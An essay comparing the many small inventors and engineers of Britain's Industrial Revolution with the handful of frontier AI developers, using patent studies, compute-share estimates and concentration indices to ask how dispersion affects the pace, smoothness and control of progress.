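# Dispersed Industrial Tinkerers and Concentrated Frontier AI Developers

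## What is being compared, and why might the number of inventors matter?

Between roughly 1760 and 1850, the Industrial Revolution changed Britain from an economy of hand tools, muscle, wind and water to one of machines, coal and factories. Important earlier inventions in Europe, such as heavy ploughs, windmills and the printing press, did little for incomes in England and Sweden, which rose and fell from the early fourteenth century to the early eighteenth with almost no lasting growth, according to *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a background paper for that year's Nobel Prize in economics. After the Industrial Revolution, improvement continued. In *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2005) contrasts growth in output per person of 0.2 percent a year with growth of 1.5 percent. Income doubles in about 350 years at the lower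 rate and about 47 at the higher.

Mokyr, who shared the 2025 prize, traces the change to what he calls useful knowledge, which is anything people know about nature that they can put to work. This includes science, but also a dyer's recipes, a table of measured temperatures and a millwright's feel for a gear. He uses the term Industrial Enlightenment for the eighteenth-century culture in which people gathered such knowledge, shared it and applied it to production. They believed that knowing more would make society richer, so they organised themselves in learned societies, workshops and coffeehouses where natural philosophers met skilled artisans. Alessandro Nuvolari (2026), in *Innovation as economic history*, points out that Mokyr's emblematic figure is the engineer John Smeaton, not the more famous James Watt. Smeaton, who cared more about which waterwheel worked best than about why it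 did, built scale models of different designs and measured how they performed under different conditions.

Mokyr also divides inventions into macroinventions and microinventions, and much of this subject depends on that distinction. *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero, 2021) quotes his original wording. A macroinvention is a radical new idea "without a clear precedent", while microinventions are "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques". Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 is a macroinvention because it opened a line of technology that had barely existed. The naval contractor William Forbes made a microinvention when he saw what Henry Cort had done with rolling mills in ironmaking and used grooved rollers to make better copper bolts for warships. Forbes is not famous, but there were a great many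 people like him.

The two classes depend on each other. British productivity growth sped up only from the early 1820s, decades after the breakthroughs of the late eighteenth century. Nuvolari and colleagues report that historians now generally attribute the delay to the time it took for streams of microinventions to turn those breakthroughs into productivity gains. On this reading, the number of inventors matters a good deal, because a country that gains mostly from small improvements made on the spot needs many people able to make them. Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, argues that no number of inventors and entrepreneurs could have produced an Industrial Revolution without artisans and engineers to read their blueprints, install and repair the equipment and scale up the models. He and Ralf Meisenzahl assembled a sample of 759 inventors to study this kind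 of refinement, and called the people who did it tweakers.

Robert Allen, another economic historian, gives the skilled mechanics a smaller role. Britain had high wages and cheap coal, so machines that saved labour and burned fuel were profitable there well before they were in France or the Netherlands. If Allen is right, these prices explain much of Britain's invention, and a different number of inventors facing them might have produced similar results. Nuvolari thinks the two accounts are probably complementary, since Britain may have needed both the ability to improve machines and a reason to buy them. That seems the safer position, and it means the number of inventors is at most one cause among several.

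### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Training starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. The company runs text, images and practice tasks through the network and, after each batch, adjusts the values to improve the outputs. The final values, called the model's weights, are stored in a large computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Some companies release open-weight models, meaning they publish the weights for others to download, run and modify. Other companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

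Compute is the computing power used to run experiments before training, train the model, and then run it for customers. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, or multiples of a widely used Nvidia chip. Compute is the main reason for the contrast with industrial Britain. A mechanic with a workshop could improve a spinning machine, but developing a frontier model takes data centres full of chips, and a handful of companies control much of the supply.

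Invention moved into large corporate laboratories long before anyone trained a language model, so some of the differences between a steam-era Lancashire workshop and a frontier AI developer also separate that workshop from an American laboratory of the 1950s. Frank Neffke, one of the researchers whose work is described in the Harvard Gazette's *Industrial research labs powered the golden age of U.S. innovation*, compares today's technology companies with Bell Labs, the telephone company laboratory whose scientists won several Nobel prizes. He observes that important AI breakthroughs now come from industrial rather than academic labs.

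### Why forecasters reach for the Industrial Revolution

In discussions of AI, takeoff means the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which it sharply speeds up economic growth. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so forecasters look for something similar in the past. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) gives the reasons for studying the industrial revolution. If growth after 1760 broke with the long-run trend, new technologies can sometimes change the whole world economy by themselves. The episode also helps forecasters judge how large an effect an ambitious technology can plausibly have. And if economic history is a series of distinct growth modes, with farming and then industry each bringing faster growth than what came before, another mode may follow.

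*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, by Ben Garfinkel, examines the historical datasets and finds very little support for the claim that economic growth had been accelerating for thousands of years. Some forecasters have argued this by fitting a curve to data from the whole period. Garfinkel is confident that growth did rise in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, forecasters have only one well-documented acceleration to reason from, so the details of that case matter more.

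The forecasts are large. An older report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes gross world product grow by about 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the rate at the time. The world economy would then double every two and a half to four years. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, cites the researcher Paul Christiano's description of even a *slow* takeoff as an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, ninety years of change would take between about eleven months and nine years. Niall Kishtainy, however, writing for the IMF (2025), thinks economics and history should make people wary of extreme predictions about technology. Mokyr declined to make any prediction when interviewed for Aventine's *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI* (2025), saying that asking him was like asking Newcomen how the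 steam engine would change the world.

Who does the inventing may not matter much for the *size* of the acceleration. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold. They identify three drivers: an AI workforce that restores increasing returns to scale, the rapid expansion of that workforce, and a burst of automation over a short period. None of these requires a particular number of developers. Neither does the argument in *Explosive growth from substitution*, which is that the Industrial Revolution took off because technology let producers substitute other inputs for land, the old limit on production, and that AI might do the same for labour. A factory owner who replaces workers with software saves the same amount whether the software came from one company or a thousand.

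Forecasters also use the precedent to predict how suddenly a takeoff would come and who would end up ahead. The number of inventors could matter a great deal to both. In *Outside View of Singularity*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson, who later disputed the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that first movers have gained a smaller advantage with each new growth mode. One of his reasons was that people have become better at sharing information. If others can adopt an insight, it can spread without the group that had it first displacing them. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but, by his account, did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe. He concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, and nothing like an AI in a basement taking over the world.

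In Hanson's argument, the advantage of being first shrinks only if knowledge leaks or people share it. An old, short reader comment beneath the post points out that farming and industrial techniques were hard to keep secret, because a rival could look at the machine and work out how it functioned. A company that keeps its code on its own server, the comment adds, gives rivals nothing to take apart. Thousands of mechanics who changed employers, visited one another's works and copied what they saw would easily meet Hanson's condition. Whether a few companies guarding their weights and training methods meet it is a question of fact that can't be settled from the historical record.

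### Four things that "dispersed" can mean

So far, "dispersed" has referred to several different facts about industrial Britain. These need separating because AI may resemble Britain in only some of them.

One point of comparison is how many people invent. In mid-eighteenth-century Britain, most mechanical inventions came from manufacturers improving their own trade. Specialists who made a living from invention and design, and called themselves engineers, appeared as a group only from about the 1770s, according to the Hoover Institution. Britain had many inventors for a single industry, but they were a tiny fraction of humanity, and invention worldwide was concentrated. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) uses a worldwide dataset of innovations assembled from Wikipedia articles and finds that, for much of history, a single continent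 or a few countries accounted for over half of them.

The number of organisations that decide what to try is distinct from the number of inventors. The Soviet Union had plenty of scientists, and it built Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow, to rival Silicon Valley. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, also in an essay for the IMF (2025), blames its failure on institutions rather than a shortage of talent. Inventors in California moved between start-ups that ran many experiments at once, while those in Zelenograd worked on projects the government assigned. Soviet firms also lacked markets and competition, so Frey's example illustrates the distinction but is weaker evidence for a rule about innovation.

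"Dispersed" can also describe how freely knowledge moves. Mokyr calls the obstacle "access costs", meaning the effort and expense of learning that a piece of knowledge exists, finding whoever will supply it most cheaply, acquiring it, and checking that it is reliable. In his terms, a discovery that one person keeps secret is part of what society knows but has little economic value. Print, better technical drawings and standard measures lowered these costs in the eighteenth century. So did travelling craftsmen, who carried skills nobody had written down.

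Lastly, the word can refer to how many people apply the results. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom O'Reilly quotes with approval, argues that when the aim is widespread adoption of a general-purpose technology, "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter". For example, a country could have one inventor of electric motors and ten thousand people fitting them into factories.

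These four can vary independently. Suppose a frontier developer runs 10,000 copies of its best model in parallel as research agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to make its training software more efficient. Judged by its number of inventors, the company looks like a whole industrial district. This count is generous, because copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, unlike 10,000 mechanics from different apprenticeships. Only one organisation makes the decisions, because the same few managers choose the problem, set the budget and say when to stop. Knowledge passes between the agents almost instantly but hardly leaves the company. If the company then sells the improved model, millions of people may apply the result. If it also publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run, study and adapt the model, so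 the number of inventors could rise sharply. The number of frontier developers would stay the same, because no additional organisation would have gained the chips to train such a model from scratch.

The contrast between the tinkerers and the frontier developers raises three questions. The most obvious is whether technology improves faster when many independent people and firms work on it or when a few very well-funded laboratories do. Growth theory gives no simple reason to presume either. The Nobel committee concludes from the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, Mokyr's fellow laureates, that market concentration can be either too high or too low for innovation.

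The number of inventors might also affect how smoothly progress arrives. Thousands of microinventions from separate workshops add up to fairly smooth progress, even if each one surprises its inventor. The same total progress might arrive in larger steps if it came from a few organisations, each releasing months of accumulated work at once.

The remaining question is control, meaning whether a leader can keep the gains to itself and whether anyone can slow or redirect the work. In the Aventine interview, Mokyr noted that the market has typically determined which inventions people adopt, often before anyone knew what effects those inventions would have, as with leaded gasoline and asbestos. A government that wanted to pause work on the steam engine in 1800 would have had to find the people improving it. A few companies with enormous data centres are much easier to find, though not necessarily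 easier to govern.

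## How dispersed was invention in industrial Britain?

Most of the people who improved machinery in industrial Britain left no record, so nobody can count them directly. The closest thing to a census is a sample of 759 people from *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (Meisenzahl and Mokyr, 2011), the源 of the term "tweaker". Meisenzahl and Mokyr built the sample because biographies of a few heroic inventors miss nearly everyone, while national averages such as literacy rates mostly describe people who invented nothing. They searched biographical dictionaries of engineers, Samuel Smiles's Victorian lives of inventors, online databases and histories of particular industries for people born between 1660 and 1830 who had invented or improved something. A patent was enough to qualify someone in principle, but they included only a small subset of patent holders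 because most left no other trace. They also left out anyone whose role was purely commercial. The only woman in the sample is Eleanor Coade, who invented a new process for making artificial stone.

Meisenzahl and Mokyr place tweakers between major inventors, who made the breakthroughs, and implementers, who built, installed, ran and maintained the equipment. Implementers needed great skill but not necessarily any creativity. In weaving, for example, Edmund Cartwright invented a power loom, William Horrocks of Stockport was one of many tweakers who improved it, and mechanics whose names nobody wrote down kept the looms running.

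The 759 worked in a wide range of industries. Where someone belonged equally to two, Meisenzahl and Mokyr counted half a person in each.

| Main field | People | Share of sample | Never took out a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles | 193 | 25% | 19% |
| Other engineering | 148 | 19% | 39% |
| Instruments | 90.5 | 12% | 65% |
| Roads, railways and canals | 89.5 | 12% | 56% |
| Iron and other metals | 51 | 7% | 29% |
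| Construction | 42 | 6% | 65% |
| All other fields | 145 | 19% | 40% |
| Whole sample | 759 | 100% | 40% |

Textile inventors make up only a quarter of the sample, and they were unusual. They patented far more often than others, perhaps because rivals could easily figure out how a textile machine worked, so secrecy gave little protection. Only about one in ten published anything or joined a learned or professional society, compared with 52 percent of the whole sample. Meisenzahl and Mokyr use these differences to argue against Robert Allen, who relies heavily on the history of textiles. In other trades, many people earned their living through their reputations. John Smeaton took out only one patent, despite a vast number of inventions, and was in great demand as a consulting engineer.

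Meisenzahl and Mokyr could identify the training of about 60 percent of the sample. Two thirds of this group had served an apprenticeship, and about a quarter had attended a university. So skill passed mainly from individual masters to their apprentices, and much of it could not be learned from books.

Who these people worked for is most relevant to a comparison with AI developers. Of the 759, 385 (51 percent) were full-time owners or independent operators, and another 82 were owners for part of their careers. Only 131 were managers or employees throughout, and the livelihoods of the remaining 161 are unknown. Meisenzahl and Mokyr report that 79 percent of the 72 most famous people in the sample, such as Watt and Richard Arkwright, were owners at some point, compared with 62 percent of the whole sample. But the gap nearly disappears when people with unknown livelihoods are excluded from the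 whole sample, which raises its share of owners to 78 percent. More than half of the owners had partners at some stage, so there were fewer firms than owners.

### Why inventors and mechanics needed each other

Watt's experience illustrates Mokyr's point that inventors depended on artisans. In 1765 Watt complained that "my principal hindrance in erecting engines is always smith-work". He came to depend on the ironmaster John Wilkinson, who could bore cylinders accurately, and on inventive employees such as William Murdoch.

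Meisenzahl and Mokyr argue that artisans needed great inventors in turn, because small improvements to an old technique eventually yield less and less. Other historians, including Liliane Hilaire-Pérez and Maxine Berg, have thought that artisans could have kept progress going by themselves, by imitating and improving one another's work. Meisenzahl and Mokyr reply that Europe had had sophisticated artisans since the late Middle Ages, so if artisans were enough, the Industrial Revolution should have come much earlier. Their reply is reasonable but not decisive, since markets and fuel prices had also changed over those centuries.

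There is better evidence that inventors needed mechanics. Several important Continental inventions, including a continuous paper-making machine and the Argand oil lamp, were first applied in Britain, and Continental employers recruited British mechanics even while British law forbade them to leave. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda add in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* that people at the time credited Britain's success largely to its abundant artisan skills, notably in metalworking. A country with enough skilled mechanics could profit from breakthroughs made elsewhere.

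### The people missing from the sample

The 759 are a small and unrepresentative part of the group that Meisenzahl and Mokyr think mattered, the top 3 to 5 percent of the workforce by skill, including millwrights, clockmakers, chemists, and skilled carpenters and metalworkers. They put the group's size in the tens of thousands, but given their percentages it may well have been larger. Even 3 percent of the workforce is below 100,000 only if the workforce is under about 3.3 million, and the 1801 census counted more than ten million people in Great Britain. Meisenzahl and Mokyr acknowledge that most of these skilled workers are impossible to trace and that survival bias is unavoidable, because a competent mechanic who did nothing but good work usually left no record.

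The economist David Mowery (2012), in *Comment on "The Rate and Direction of Invention"*, notes that the sample contains only successful tweakers, and probably only the most successful. Nobody knows how many others tried. Suppose that 1,000 people tried to improve looms and 100 tried to improve telescopes, and that 50 in each group succeeded well enough to enter a biographical dictionary. The sample would show invention spread evenly over the two trades, even though ten times as many people worked on looms and the success rate was ten times higher for telescopes. This weakens the case that British invention advanced across a wide range of trades.

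Mowery also objects that Meisenzahl and Mokyr do not explain how they distinguished tweakers from inventors. Many people did both kinds of work during their careers, and the 72 stars come from the same sample as everyone else. The distinction seems clear enough to me as an idea, but we cannot use the sample of 759 to estimate what share of Britain's progress came from tweaking.

Victorian taste also shaped which inventors appear in the sources. Meisenzahl and Mokyr checked and supplemented their entries with the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*, which keeps every entry from its Victorian predecessor. In *The Pitfalls of Prosopography*, MacLeod and Nuvolari (2006) found only 383 inventors born between 1650 and 1850 among the Victorian dictionary's 29,120 entries. Its editors invited suggestions from the readers of a literary weekly, mostly from the upper levels of British society.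 R. B. Prosser, who wrote forty of the inventors' entries, had also published a careful book on the inventors of Birmingham. Most of the people in that book were left out of the dictionary.

### A habit that people caught from one another

The historian Anton Howes argues that innovation is a practice that spreads from person to person, and that people took it up after acquiring an "improving mentality", a habit of looking for things to make better. In *Is Innovation in Human Nature?*, he objects that the usual explanations, such as skills, secure property, patents and rising demand, all assume that people had always seen innovation as an option and were waiting for it to become worthwhile, whereas he thinks most people in most societies never considered it.

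Howes bases this on the lives of individual innovators. *Innovators working together* (van Dulken, 2016) reports that an early version of the work covered 677 people active between 1651 and 1851, at least 83 percent of whom shared innovation instead of keeping everything to themselves. The later dataset, which Howes discussed on the podcast Economics Detective (2017), has more than 1,000 innovators. Many of them knew one another, and a large fraction worked outside their expertise. In *Capitalism's Cradle*, Howes mentions a carpenter who transformed clockmaking, a lawyer who developed artillery and an art dealer who sold his collection to lay an underwater telegraph line.

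People who moved into unfamiliar trades are the best evidence for Howes's view, because apprenticeship cannot explain why a lawyer took up artillery. The 83 percent figure is less persuasive, because innovators who lectured, published or funded others were more likely to leave a record, so almost any list of known innovators will contain too many people who shared their work or supported others. It is also hard to tell whether acquaintances inspired one another or met because they already had the same interests. If Howes is right, though, Britain's innovators were less independent of one another than their separate workshops make them seem.

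### Where British and French inventors worked

As Mowery pointed out, a claim about Britain's special advantage needs a comparison with other countries. French patent records allow one because France issued separate patents for new inventions and for ideas imported from abroad, most of which came from Britain. Hallmann, Rosenberger and Yavuz (*Invention and Technological Leadership during the Industrial Revolution*, 2021) used these records for 1791 to 1855 to compare the two countries. They estimate that Britain was about three times as inventive as France in spinning and steam engines, France was about twice as inventive as Britain in watches and hydraulic pumps, and the two were level in chemical products. Industries with many French inventions also tended to have many imported ones (correlation 0.83). The estimates depend partly on historians' judgements about the fields in which the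 two countries were level, but they make it hard to treat the acceleration of invention as purely British.

France also had many inventors. *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution* (Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann, 2024) identifies about 10,500 people who took out French patents between 1791 and 1844, and 8,980 who took out British ones over the much longer period from 1700 to 1849. French inventors could choose shorter and cheaper patents, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but they don't support the idea that Britain pulled ahead because it had more inventors.

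Rosenberger and colleagues propose that British inventors worked on more useful problems. An advance in machine tools helps people in many other trades, while an advance in shoemaking mostly helps shoemakers. To measure such spillovers, they looked at how often inventors who patented in one technology later patented in another. If steam-engine patentees often went on to patent pumps, for example, the researchers inferred that knowledge of engines helped with pumps. When they tested the method on American patents from 1970 to 2014, it produced a network very similar to the one built from patent citations.

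In their model, each technology has a weight for how central it is, and the weights add up to one. The effect on growth is the sum of each technology's weight times the natural logarithm of its number of researchers. Suppose there are two technologies, machine tools with a weight of 0.8 and shoemaking with 0.2. A country with 80 inventors in machine tools and 20 in shoemaking scores 4.1, while a country with 20 in machine tools and 80 in shoemaking scores 3.3. To match the first country's score without changing its own proportions, the second would need about 230 inventors instead of 100.

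British inventors worked in more central technologies than French inventors, even when Rosenberger and colleagues compared the two groups within the same country's patent records. They also found that after a macroinvention appeared, patenting rose in the technologies that drew on it but not in those that fed into it, which suggests the spillovers were real. British industry grew by 3.1 to 3.5 percent a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, and French industry by 1.9 to 2.5 percent. They attribute about half of this gap to the technologies in which the inventors worked, with steam engines contributing most. The model doesn't explain why inventors chose their fields, so the result is compatible with both Mokyr's explanation that British mechanics had the right skills and Allen's that coal was cheap and labour expensive.

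### A few valuable patents among thousands

Counting inventors or patents treats every invention as equal. *Bennet Woodcroft and the value of English patents, 1617–1841* (Nuvolari and Tartari, 2011) estimates how much patents differed in value, using an index that the patent official Bennet Woodcroft published in 1855. For each patent, Woodcroft listed the engineering journals, law reports and other publications that mentioned it. Nuvolari and Tartari treated the number of mentions, adjusted for the growth of technical publishing, as a sign of value. A few patents attracted most of the attention, much as with modern patents. High-scoring patents also came from fewer industries than patents in general and clustered in the years from 1762 to 1801.

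Many of the other patents were worth very little, since officials registered them without checking whether the inventions worked. Nuvolari and Tartari cite an examination of 2,010 nineteenth-century British steam-engineering patents, 365 of which were for perpetual-motion machines or other devices that could not have worked.

Mentions measure fame as well as usefulness, and a patent that caused a lawsuit would be mentioned more often. The index also leaves out everything that nobody patented, including much of the tweakers' work. Counting thousands of small unpatented improvements would make the typical invention look even less valuable, but together they might have been worth a great deal. The skew in patents therefore doesn't show how much of the total gain came from the few inventions at the top.

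### The rise of the professional engineer

Invention also became more specialised. In *The Rise of the Engineer* (2022), the economic historian Walker Hanlon linked British patents from 1700 to 1849 to 8,328 individual inventors. Engineers' share of patents rose from almost nothing before 1760 to about 10 percent in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 20 percent by the 1840s and nearly 30 percent by the 1860s. France had no comparable rise, and many of the engineers who patented there were British.

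Engineers averaged 2.07 patents each, against 1.52 for all inventors, and their patents scored higher on most measures of quality. They also worked across a wider range of technologies and more often with co-inventors. Joseph Bramah first appears in the patent records in 1778 as a cabinet maker. By 1795 he was calling himself an engineer, and he went on to patent a beer engine, a machine for numbering banknotes and a fountain pen. Hanlon found that people who adopted the title, as Bramah did, then produced between 0.07 and 0.27 more patents a year, compared with an average of 0.32. Better inventors choosing to become engineers therefore doesn't explain the whole difference between engineers and others, although a person might also have adopted the title just as business was picking up.

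Professionals were especially prominent among the inventors of major breakthroughs. Nuvolari and colleagues, who combined Woodcroft's index with modern histories and biographical dictionaries, found that engineers produced most of the patented macroinventions. Allen had expected these to come from outsiders to the trade. The finding is in some tension with Howes's examples of the lawyer and the art dealer, but less than it first appears, because engineers could apply their expertise in trades where they were outsiders, as Bramah did in brewing, banking and stationery.

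### How far "dispersed" is accurate

Industrial Britain's inventors were a small elite. Meisenzahl and Mokyr conclude that "a few thousand individuals" may have carried the Industrial Revolution. Within that elite, a minority of specialists in a few industries produced a disproportionate share of the most valuable patents.

But even the specialists were numerous. Hanlon's figures imply that roughly 800 of the patentees were engineers. Together these engineers held about 14 percent of the patents over the whole period, and an inventor with twenty patents would have held less than 0.2 percent. Hanlon's analysis includes 652 inventors who patented between 1770 and 1789 and 4,215 who patented between 1830 and 1849, so the number of active patentees grew even as engineers took a larger share of the work.

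Invention was most dispersed in who decided what to try. Most of the tweakers whose livelihoods are known worked for themselves or with partners at some point, and they could pursue an idea without asking a central laboratory for permission or funds. Civil engineering was a partial exception, because after 1750 experienced engineers with established firms increasingly ran the major projects. Elsewhere, a single patent could restrict what others could legally build, as Watt's did for steam engines, even when hundreds of mechanics were able to improve the design.

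## How concentrated is frontier AI development?

In industrial Britain, an inventor with twenty patents held less than 0.2 percent of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The gap is at least fiftyfold, though the exact ratio means little because patents are an output and compute is an input. Epoch AI is a research group that bases such estimates on company disclosures, press reports and analysts' figures.

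Some layers of the AI industry look more concentrated than others. The concentration index measures each layer on the same scale by adding up the squares of the participants' shares. A single firm with the entire share scores 1, and four equal firms score 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of equal-sized participants, which is four in the second case.

### Who makes and owns the chips

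Chip design is more concentrated than anything the AI developers do themselves. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents from all makers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A 65 percent share contributes 0.42 to the index, so even if every other designer were tiny, the market would be equivalent to one with fewer than two and a half equal-sized suppliers.

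Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Google alone holds about 25 percent, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). If the other four companies had equal amounts and each remaining owner had very little, the index would give about nine equal-sized owners. The real holdings are more uneven, so nine is an upper limit.

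Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers, although this figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. The split is a little less lopsided by location. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

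The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that decide how to use them. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google therefore supplies a competitor of its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from another competitor, SpaceX. Together with part of a second site, this could cost up to $15 billion a year. The hyperscalers use the rest of their chips for their own AI laboratories and for products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes the relative size of these uses as quite unclear.

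### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
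| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave almost the same result, 1.64 million chips. The estimate for Anthropic may be biased because it relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses.

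The concentration index for the five medians is 0.22, which corresponds to 4.5 equal-sized laboratories. The uncertainty does not change this result much. The most uneven combination of values from the ranges gives 3.6 laboratories, and the most even gives 4.9.

However, the index covers only five companies, so the effective number can't exceed five. The most important omission is Chinese developers. All Chinese companies together own about 5 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents, or about 1 million, which is less than Anthropic alone uses. Including that compute raises the effective number from 4.5 to between 5.4 and 6.1, depending on how many developers share it. That is still very few developers, and the range is probably too high because Chinese companies also use their chips for purposes other than frontier AI.

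The five look much less dominant when measured against all the world's compute. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they probably used under half of it. The uncertainty is mostly about how many of the 20 million chips sold were running at the end of 2025. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million were running, and the medians in the table add up to 38 percent of them. If it took two quarters, only about 12 million were running, and the share would be just over half. Smaller developers and companies that run open-weight models use some of the remaining compute. A good deal of it has little to do with chatbots. For example, the systems that choose posts for an Instagram feed are large AI models, and Meta divided its chips about equally between such systems and frontier AI in mid-2025.

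If the remaining users were all very small, the index for the 16 million chips in operation worldwide would be 0.033, equivalent to about 31 equal-sized users. The same five companies therefore give an effective number of 4.5 if we measure who trains frontier models, and up to 31 if we measure who uses AI chips. The smaller number is more relevant to a comparison with Britain's inventors, because someone who uses a chip to recommend videos is usually not trying to invent anything. Even the laboratories use much of their compute to serve customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, which suggests that its research took up about 5 percent of the world's working AI compute.

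Spending since then suggests that concentration is increasing. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, 2026, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. The world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Because the price of a given level of chip performance is also falling, the two companies' computing power should be growing faster than their spending, and their share of the world total should be rising. Rentals between competitors also affect concentration. If Anthropic, rather than SpaceXAI, had already been using the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in December 2025, the effective number of laboratories would have been 4.2 instead of 4.5.

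In a May article, Epoch AI considers a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. The two companies could not keep outgrowing the total at this rate, because once they use most of the chips, they can expand only about as fast as manufacturers make more.

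### Whose models are near the frontier

Compute is an imperfect guide to who has the best models. Meta used almost as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI describes Meta as spending heavily to catch up. Several Chinese developers have produced strong models with much smaller budgets. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes several organisations in both countries as competing near the edge of AI capabilities. The frontier includes only one company if it is defined as the single best model, but perhaps a dozen if it includes models several months behind.

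Newcomers can also come from other industries. Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, announced a 1.6-trillion-parameter model and said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese-made chips (Fortune, 2026). Manufacturers in eighteenth-century Britain similarly moved into other trades, although Meituan needed far more capital than a carpenter who took up clockmaking.

Revenue is more concentrated than model quality. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion by August 2026. It also cites an estimate of about $175 billion in June for all generative AI, which gives the two companies somewhat more than half the market. The share is approximate because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the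 part it keeps.

Six leading Chinese firms together earned about $11 billion, roughly a tenth as much, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate*. Zhang Yaqi (2026), in a Chinese-language article for the news site Wallstreetcn, lists about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Zhipu (also called Z.ai), $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. These figures give an index of 0.23 and an effective number of 4.4, almost the same as for compute among the five American laboratories. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly cover sales of access to models, so this compares one line of business rather than whole companies.

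### Why so few companies train frontier models

Training and research are largely fixed costs, which a developer pays however many customers it has. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and about half of its compute went to research and development. That is about $8 billion, or $8 for each of its roughly one billion users. A competitor that did the same research for 10 million users would have to recover about $800 from each.

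Much of this money pays for experiments and other research rather than the training run that produces the final model. Epoch AI found that this work used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A follower that already knew which experiments had succeeded could skip much of this work, so its fixed cost would be lower than the leader's.

The buildings and hardware are also expensive. A typical data centre drawing one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided most of this apparent barrier to entry by renting. Renting lets a company without its own data centres compete with Google if investors or customers will pay the rent.

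Customers have paid a growing part of the cost over the last two years. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its compute spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion that quarter to about $6 billion the next. Investors still cover a large gap. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together spend over $30 billion a year more than they take in, mostly because of training costs.

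So far, this loop has not locked in whoever leads. Anthropic began 2025 with about $1 billion in annual revenue, far behind OpenAI, but had overtaken it by mid-2026. SpaceXAI had hundreds of thousands of chips and rented many of them to Anthropic, presumably because they earned more that way. The loop appears to widen the gap between the leading group and everyone else without fixing the order within the group.

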